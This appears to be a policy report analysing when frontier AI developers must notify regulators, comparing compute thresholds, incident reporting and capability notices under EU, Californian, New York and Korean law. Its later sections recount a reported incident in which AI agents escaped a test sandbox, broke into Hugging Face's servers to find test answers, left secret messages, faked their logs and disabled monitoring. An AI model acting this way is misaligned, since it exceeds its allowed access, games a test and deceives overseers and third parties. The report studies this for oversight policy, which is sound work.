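# What makes an AI developer notify a regulator: training compute, incidents and dangerous capabilities

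## What counts as a regulatory trigger, and what a halt would need from one

A notice trigger is an event or finding that obliges a company to tell a regulator something by a deadline. Several governments now apply such triggers to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The European Union included them in its AI Act of 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

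Three kinds of fact can require an AI developer to notify a regulator. The first is training compute. A developer must give notice when the total number of operations used to train a model passes a legal threshold, even though nobody yet knows what the model can do. The second is an incident, such as a model already in use breaking into a hospital's network and patients being harmed as a result. The third is a dangerous capability, such as when the developer's own testers find that a model could coach a novice through making a nerve agent, even if nobody outside the company has ever asked it to. This report calls the resulting duties compute notice, incident notice and capability notice. As of December 2026, compute notices and incident notices are law in several places, while capability notices exist mostly in bills and proposals. One bill in the US House of Representatives would make developers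 report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The kind of fact that triggers a notice determines how much work has to come before it. An incident leaves victims, or at least traces, even if nobody was looking, but a capability can exist in a model for months without leaving any, so a capability notice depends on someone having run a test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes a similar point about prohibitions, that a ban on a capability implies evaluating models in advance, while a ban on an outcome implies incident reports and liability.

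A notice based on training compute requires only a count of operations. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold is a total, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal rule applies.

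### The parts of a notice trigger

Every notice trigger has six parts, whether or not its drafters spelled them out:

- the fact that sets it off
- who is in a position to observe that fact
- how sure they must be
- the deadline, and the moment from which it runs
- the recipient
- what the recipient may then do

Drafters tend to focus on the fact a trigger depends on, but the problem is often who can observe it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reporting criteria against ten AI incidents and variations on them. It found that the criteria depend on what data exists and who holds it, and on how the rules define an incident. A threshold that requires data nobody holds cannot work, however well it is worded. In the paper's example, a developer sees its model help someone with a weapon but never sees the resulting harm, which happens outside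 the developer's systems. If a rule requires confirmed harm, as California's mostly does, the developer may have nothing to report, even though it is the only party that knows about the help.

A trigger must also specify how sure the observer has to be. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks set a very low bar for a few diseases. Gomez and colleagues note that any occurrence of smallpox requires notification, whatever the number of cases. Evidence of a dangerous capability (something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way) is seldom as clear. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*. A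 law could require companies to report such a result or not, but it has to specify which.

There is a decent case for choosing the lower threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses a government-led project, sets the threshold for reporting a capability below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and the same reasoning applies to private developers. A notice burdens a company much less than a halt does, so false alarms are more tolerable, though they still have drawbacks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), an early proposal for capability notices based on interviews with 66 experts, warns that vague definitions could produce both too many reports, from companies afraid of liability for staying silent, and too few, from companies unsure that the law protects them if they report.

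New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A deadline for reporting a capability is harder to set, because nobody knows about the capability when it first appears. The deadline has to run from when a test finds the capability, or from when someone reads the result and accepts what it means, and a company has some control over all of those dates.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer finds, partway through a training run, that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells a government coordinator, who passes the report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security. Federal agencies later use the model to find and patch vulnerabilities. Nobody in the scenario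 stops the training run. The notice is meant to give defenders time, and its recipients have the powers needed for defense. A notice meant to stop training would have to go to a recipient with quite different powers.

### Rules that resemble triggers

Much confusion about AI reporting comes from treating other legal provisions as notice triggers. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to register by January 1, 2027, publish safety frameworks, and file the 72-hour incident reports, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Only the incident report has a notice trigger in the sense used here. The revenue test is a scope condition, which determines whether the law covers a developer but gives the state no information about any model.

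Writers on AI law often use "trigger" for scope conditions too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use the word for whatever brings a company under a statute, and they propose a spending test, such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They reject dangerous model properties as a trigger because such properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to ascertain, and because a company that would come under regulation by finding one has a reason not to look.

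Capability notices face the full measurement problem but only part of the incentive problem. If spending or compute already brings a developer under the law, and the law requires it to test, then not testing is itself a breach. The developer could still test half-heartedly, which is harder to police. The argument is therefore strongest against using a capability to decide which developers the law covers, and a good deal weaker against requiring developers already covered to report one.

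Compute can play either role. The EU's threshold both brings a model under the stricter part of the AI Act and triggers a notice, which is one reason people confuse the two roles. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, proposes a cleaner division in which compute is used to choose which models to monitor and test, and restrictions depend only on the test results.

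A scheduled report is due at fixed intervals or at release, whatever the developer has found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an example from California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A summary might well reveal a dangerous capability. But on the three-month schedule, a finding made the day after one summary is sent can wait about ninety days for the next, and that delay matters a great deal if the aim is to trigger a halt.

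A publication duty makes information available to the public. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess capability thresholds, the stated levels of a dangerous capability at which some action is due. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, reproduces the text. Publishing a threshold is useful to a regulator, but it does not notify the regulator that a particular model has crossed it.

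### How developers make and test a frontier model

Whether a notice can arrive in time depends on the order of events inside a company. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual stages. The developer collects and cleans data, then pre-trains the model by feeding it enormous quantities of text, images or other material until it has picked up broad knowledge. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learns, and whoever has them can run the model.

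After pre-training comes post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, alternating between such techniques and tests until it is satisfied with the results. Post-training uses less computing power than pre-training, but a growing share of recent gains in ability has come from it. The developer then connects the model to other software and starts using it, often inside the company first. This internal use can begin well before the public hears of the model, and outsiders know little about it. Finally, the developer releases the model, either through a service it controls or by letting anyone download the weights.

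Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, can happen at any of these points. Company policies typically provide for them during training and before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A serious evaluation includes elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, because a model that fails a task when asked plainly may manage it with better prompting, extra tools or a little more training. Even good evaluations can miss capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

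### An invented training run

The effects of different triggers are easiest to compare on a single timeline. The training run below is invented, but its size and length are in the range Bengio and colleagues give. A company uses about 145,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, for a total of about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP a second, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Training, including the later stages, lasts 100 days.

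| End of day | What happens | Training compute so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Run reaches 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 |
| 20 | Run reaches 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 |
| 45 | A dangerous capability is first present | 2.25 × 10^26 |
| 100 | Training ends | 5 × 10^26 |
| 110 | Internal use starts | 5 × 10^26 |
| 160 | Release | 5 × 10^26 |

"First present" on day 45 means that a good enough test would find the capability in a copy of the partly trained model saved that day, but not in the previous day's copy. The capability can be present without anyone knowing. A real capability would probably emerge gradually, and experts could argue for weeks about the date. Post-training would also use the chips less evenly than the example assumes. The example uses a sharp date and a steady daily rate to make the intervals easy to calculate. The capability appears 55 days before training ends, 65 days before internal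 use and 115 days before release.

### What a halt would need

A conditional halt is a rule that training must stop if a stated condition is met, here that the model has reached a capability threshold. The idea comes from the if-then commitments described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky's example is a model whose advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He argues that a developer that cannot stop users from extracting such advice, or cannot keep terrorists from obtaining the weights, should not even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

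Some companies have voluntarily set conditions for halting development, which appear in eight of the twelve safety policies METR surveyed. Under these policies, the company runs the tests, reads the results and decides whether to halt, so the arrangement can work without notifying the government. If the law requires a halt and an outside body enforces it, that body needs information from the company, and the trigger for providing it has to meet four requirements.

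To allow a halt, a trigger has to fire before training ends. In the invented run, training ends on day 100. A notice on day 110, prompted by internal use, might still protect the public from a bad release, but there is no run left to stop, and the finished weights have been on the company's servers for ten days. The earliest useful notice could come somewhat before day 45, since Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.

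The notice also has to concern the capability itself, though this is disputed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that a pause should depend mainly on compute, because evaluations for dangerous capabilities cannot catch failures that nobody has thought to test for. It would use evaluations to adjust the compute threshold over time. Its argument is a serious one for anyone worried mainly about unforeseen failures. But a compute trigger only caps the size of runs, so it halts every run above a certain size, including harmless ones, and misses a dangerous model that took less compute to train. A rule whose condition is a capability needs evidence about that capability, and a run reaching 10^26 FLOP on day 20 is at best a reason to start testing.

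The notice must also reach someone with the power to act, and soon enough for them to use it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that three proposals before the US Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. Blocking a release is also a narrower power than ordering a company to stop training, and a recipient who can only block releases could not act on what happens on day 45 until day 160.

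Finally, someone other than the developer must be able to check that the trigger has been met. A company could lose weeks of work on 145,000 chips in a halt, which gives it a strong reason to read an ambiguous result generously, and rivals would want to know that the rule binds everyone. Checking is difficult even for compute, the easiest of the three facts to measure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists as an advantage of compute that outsiders can verify it after training, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of confirming them. To check a capability finding, an official would need access to an unfinished model and people skilled enough to repeat the test.

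Does any notice trigger now in law meet all four requirements?

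## Notice that a training run is large

The European Union's compute notice easily meets the requirement on timing, since a developer has to send it before training ends and often before training starts. It does much less well on content. The regulator receives the number of training operations, even though the two articles of the AI Act that create the duty seem, on a first reading, to be about what a model can do.

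### Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers, the Act's term for companies that develop models and put them on the EU market, have extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes, without requiring any tests, that it has high-impact capabilities.

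The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider whose model meets the high-impact condition to notify the Commission without delay. The provider must do so no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

Read literally, the article would require a developer to report a model whose tests showed it matching the world's best, whatever its size. The Commission reads the duty more narrowly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recognize only two triggers until the Commission adopts further benchmarks: a model's compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or a company heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The second trigger also depends on compute, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one third of the compute used for the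 original model. For now, under the guidelines, a developer that builds a remarkably efficient model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to report it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though, so a judge could still apply the article literally.

Well before training starts, a provider can already know that a model will cross the threshold. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that training on this scale takes a lot of planning, including reserving compute in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Early notice gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, time to prepare for a release. According to the recital, this is especially important for open-source models, because compliance problems are harder to fix after release.

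The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out how to apply the recital. A provider estimates the total compute before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is below that, the provider keeps tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, including during training, and notifies the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Providers file it through EU SEND, a secure platform.

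### Counting the operations

A developer can work out the number without much trouble, and the guidelines offer two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed they achieve (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Each chip in the invented run does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, which could be 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15. Multiplying that rate by 145,000 chips and 8.64 million seconds gives a total of about 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

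The other method calculates training compute (C) from the size of the model and its training data instead of from the chips. For some large language models of a standard design, the guidelines give C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, plus four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens also comes to about 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. An official with either set of figures could quickly check the company's arithmetic, but that wouldn't show whether the figures are true.

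Deciding which compute to count takes more judgment. Providers generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Providers don't count evaluations, failed experiments, or the auxiliary models that score outputs during training. Another important exclusion is the compute that trained the "parent" model used in distillation, the technique of training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

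Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a company that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could, in good faith, be on course to slightly exceed the 10^25 threshold. That margin is too small to create doubt about a run fifty times over the threshold.

### Contesting the classification, and designation by the Commission

When it notifies, a provider can argue that its model, although over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. Safeguards do not count as an argument, because a model with good safeguards still has the underlying capabilities. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts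 the arguments, the duties end from the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

An ordinary notice contains no evidence about capabilities, so the only providers who send such evidence are those arguing that their models are unremarkable.

The Commission can also designate a model without a notice, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data and the training compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if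 it has new reasons. If a provider fails to give a required notice, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

### What "high-impact" means

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This threshold depends on what other models can do, and the Commission's guidelines state explicitly that it is not a fixed level of capability and will change as models improve.

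A model can be more or less dangerous than its rank among other models suggests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that used as much compute to train a model today would cross the EU threshold, but could reasonably argue that its model is far from the most advanced.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose a model that can coach a novice through making a nerve agent is among the world's best when it appears. Three years later, a new model with the same ability might be well behind the frontier. It would be just as dangerous, but its provider could contest the classification by arguing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities. The Commission could try to designate it, but designation also requires capabilities or impact equivalent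 to those of the most advanced models. So even if the Commission adopted benchmarks and made the capability condition work as written, the regulator would learn from the notice only that a model was very good by the standards of its day, not that it could help someone make a weapon.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act have not changed, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The official consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks the amendments made by the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, and none are in these two articles.

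The duty to notify has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could only begin enforcing it a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

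It is less clear that the AI Office could catch a false compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on such figures, and the issue has since reached EU leaders. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November by civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute.

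The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it may not cover models that a company never intends to sell. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes this as a structural gap in the law. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) replies that companies cannot assume that models kept in-house are out of scope. The Commission takes a position between the two, counting internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The dispute matters in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Andrš notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role.

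A developer that plans an ordinary European release cannot avoid notification this way. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run. In its guidelines, it expected companies already training systemic-risk models for the EU market in August 2025 to notify it within two weeks of the rules taking effect.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, which also appeared in the since-revoked US executive order of 2023. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the total. A developer is covered from the start of training if it intends to exceed the threshold, and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue has additional duties. These thresholds determine who must comply, but the law doesn't require a developer to tell the state that a run has reached 10^26 FLOP or that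 such a run is about to begin. Huxiu observes that the core disclosure duties in the state laws are still tied to deployment, although Illinois's law explicitly mentions development.

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to a register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services. The statement includes the company's identity, its owners and a point of contact, but not the size or abilities of any particular model. A company that has already filed does not have to file again when it starts a larger training run.

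South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has a compute threshold, set by decree at 10^26 FLOP. Companies above it must identify and reduce risks over the life of the system, have a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The law sets no separate deadline for reporting that a run has crossed the threshold, whereas the EU requires notice within two weeks. The Korean submissions are reports on risk management and may well be more informative than a European compute notice.

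| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | What the developer must send when a run crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | An estimate of the compute, within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million, for additional duties | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | Nothing about the model; the company files a statement about itself |
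| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | None for the safety duties | Nothing at the crossing; the company submits the results of its risk management |

Suppose the company in the invented run settles its training plan 60 days before training starts. Its notice to the Commission is then due 46 days before training starts, and 91 days before the dangerous capability appears. Even a company that did not foresee crossing the threshold would have to notify the Commission by day 16, two weeks after the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 2. The company sends California nothing when the run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 20, and it has already given New York its address.

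In its European notice, the company would state that the run will use 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and explain the calculation. When the capability appears on day 45, Article 52 does not require a second notice, so the AI Office could learn about it only through other channels, such as the reports that companies make under the EU's Code of Practice. If the company carried out ten runs of this size and only one produced the capability, the ten notices would be identical.

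### The case for compute

The main reason to use compute, even though it cannot distinguish those ten runs, is that it is available before the run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* emphasizes that compute is quantifiable and gives regulators a chance to intervene early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold can prompt an audit or risk assessment before training starts. Without one, according to the paper, governments had to wait for evidence of harm or speculate about where harm might occur. A threshold also exempts everyone below it, so a university group training a small model does not have to prove that the model is harmless.

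Training compute is also fairly hard to dispute, at least among people who can see the company's records. Experts are unlikely to disagree for long about how many chips ran for how many days, though they may disagree for weeks about whether a model gives meaningful help to someone planning a poisoning. Compute is harder to determine from outside the company. When developers published too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

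Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's ability because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the proxy is imperfect but considers it the most suitable approach at present.

### How the link to capability loosens

Researchers disagree on whether compute thresholds are good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts the literature into supporters of well-designed thresholds, critics such as Hooker who consider compute a poor proxy for risk, and those who would use compute only alongside more direct measures of risk. Several mechanisms support the critics' view, and most get stronger over time.

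Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. In the invented run, the dangerous capability appears at 2.25 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for it halves every year and the legal thresholds stay the same, a developer could produce the same dangerous capability after about 14 months without reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American laws. After four and a half years, a developer could do so without reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25.

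The laws do count later training stages, but they count every operation equally, although some add far more ability than others. The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model leaves an especially wide gap. If the developer of the invented model published its weights, another company could train it further with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, sixteen times the EU threshold, without having to notify the regulator, because that is less than a third of the original run's compute.

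Distillation can transfer ability to a model whose counted training compute is small. A developer could train a student model on the outputs of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP parent, count only the compute used to generate the data and train the student, and stay below 10^25 FLOP. The student would probably be weaker than its parent overall, but it might be just as strong in the capability that concerns a regulator.

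A model also uses compute after training, when it answers questions. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on compute used after training. When Epoch AI tried to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, it declined to infer a figure from benchmark scores because the relationship between training compute and performance might be different for reasoning models.

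The number of models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP keeps growing. Epoch AI's list, which stops around the middle of 2025, has 33 models at or above the threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. Epoch AI also projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Its 2025 list has numerical estimates that high for only two models. Adding the other 28 or so to the 33 suggests roughly 60 models above the EU threshold as of December 2026, before counting any newer ones between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

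The compute of the largest training run is growing faster still, by 4.6 times a year in Epoch AI's median projection. At that rate, a threshold that matched the largest run when it was set would be fifty times too low to single out the largest runs after about two and a half years.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, as long as the threshold serves only as a first filter that selects models for testing. Many false alarms are acceptable in such a filter if each takes little work to handle, and a European notice requires only a short letter from the developer. It then matters little that a 10^25 FLOP model usually turns out to be unremarkable.

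I find this reply convincing about false alarms and much less so about misses, which are what distillation, cheaper algorithms and longer reasoning produce.

The usual remedy is to update the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that governments can readily change, and Article 51 gives the Commission the power to do so. But no single threshold can both exclude ordinary models and catch dangerous ones for long. Larger frontier runs are a reason to raise it, so that the AI Office does not have to supervise hundreds of ordinary models, while more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make dangerous abilities possible in smaller runs.

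The Act relies on designation for models below the threshold. The Commission can designate a distilled model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP if it concludes that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, but it first has to find out that the model exists and what it can do, and it will not learn either from the compute notice.

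## Notice that something has gone wrong

An incident report can give a regulator evidence of what a model has done, which a compute notice cannot. The amount of evidence depends on which events the law counts as incidents. California's law, the first of its kind in the United States, mostly counts events that have killed or injured someone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's servers, and state officials concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to tell them.

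### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill lists four kinds of incident.

One reportable incident is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including altering them or copying them out, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough. If a criminal group copied a model's weights and ran them on its own servers, the developer would have nothing to report under this clause until someone got hurt, and by then it might have no way to connect the injury to the theft.

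Loss of control over a frontier model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The statute does not define loss of control.

The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. No other clause covers property damage, so if a model acting on its own attacked a hospital chain's billing system, at a cost of $300 million but with no injuries, the developer would probably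 not have to report it.

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, but not one that lies only to its users. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

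The deception clause is California's closest equivalent to a capability notice, because it can apply before a model has done any damage. Its exception for evaluations makes sense because testers provoke deception on purpose, and a duty to report every success would discourage them from trying. But the exception also excludes the most likely source of evidence, the tests developers design to find deception.

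This fits poorly with the legislature's stated purpose for incident reporting. The legislature wrote in its findings that reports let the government respond effectively "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Under three of the four clauses, the government gets no report until a capability has already injured people or destroyed property on a huge scale.

The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description of the incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item shows that the duty extends to unreleased models. The developer doesn't have to attach test results. Developers submit SB 53's separate summaries of the risks from internal use on a schedule.

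### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories.

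The testers had asked for hacking only inside the sandbox, but the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then moved through OpenAI's research network, gaining higher privileges, until they reached a computer with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its servers using stolen credentials and other methods.

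The models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face said the models had accessed five customer datasets. The company found and stopped the break-in without outside help, and OpenAI realized only days later that its own test was responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced its models' role on July 21.

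In late August, the AI research centers METR and Redwood Research published an independent report. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the report found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, but it limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

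After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' infrastructure. The models had reached the open internet through a misconfigured test environment. The Assembly's account of this review shows that incidents leave traces, but a company may not look at them until a competitor's disclosure gives it a reason to.

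### Why the state expected no report

On August 10, two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to a transcript from CalMatters. He had told the committees earlier that the state knew about the incidents through voluntary disclosure.

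Snow did not go through the definition. Bauer-Kahan came closer in her next question, listing the law's tests for the size of the model and the company, then injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The state's conclusion is easy to accept for most of the definition. Nobody has reported a death or an injury from the break-in, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Without an injury, it made no legal difference whether OpenAI had lost control of its models. OpenAI's witness told the committees that loss of control had technical and legal meanings, which depended on things like whether the model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. He declined to classify the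 incident until the company finished its investigation.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss, and much of the public discussion left it out. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing describes reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and doesn't mention deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

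If the agents faked their logs to get around OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion arguably does not apply. Whether the incident was reportable would then depend on whether their behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law names autonomous cyberattacks among the conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, and these models had just carried one out against a company unconnected to the test. But they were trying to get the answers to a test, which is far less serious than causing 50 casualties. The state may well have reached the right answer, but Snow testified about two weeks before the investigators published their findings on the logs, and neither his answer nor the statement quoted by Mission Local addresses deception.

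In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This is a clearer test of the clause, because the exception for evaluations doesn't apply if the agents were doing ordinary work. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined.

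### The subpoena, the lawsuits and the Medicare breach

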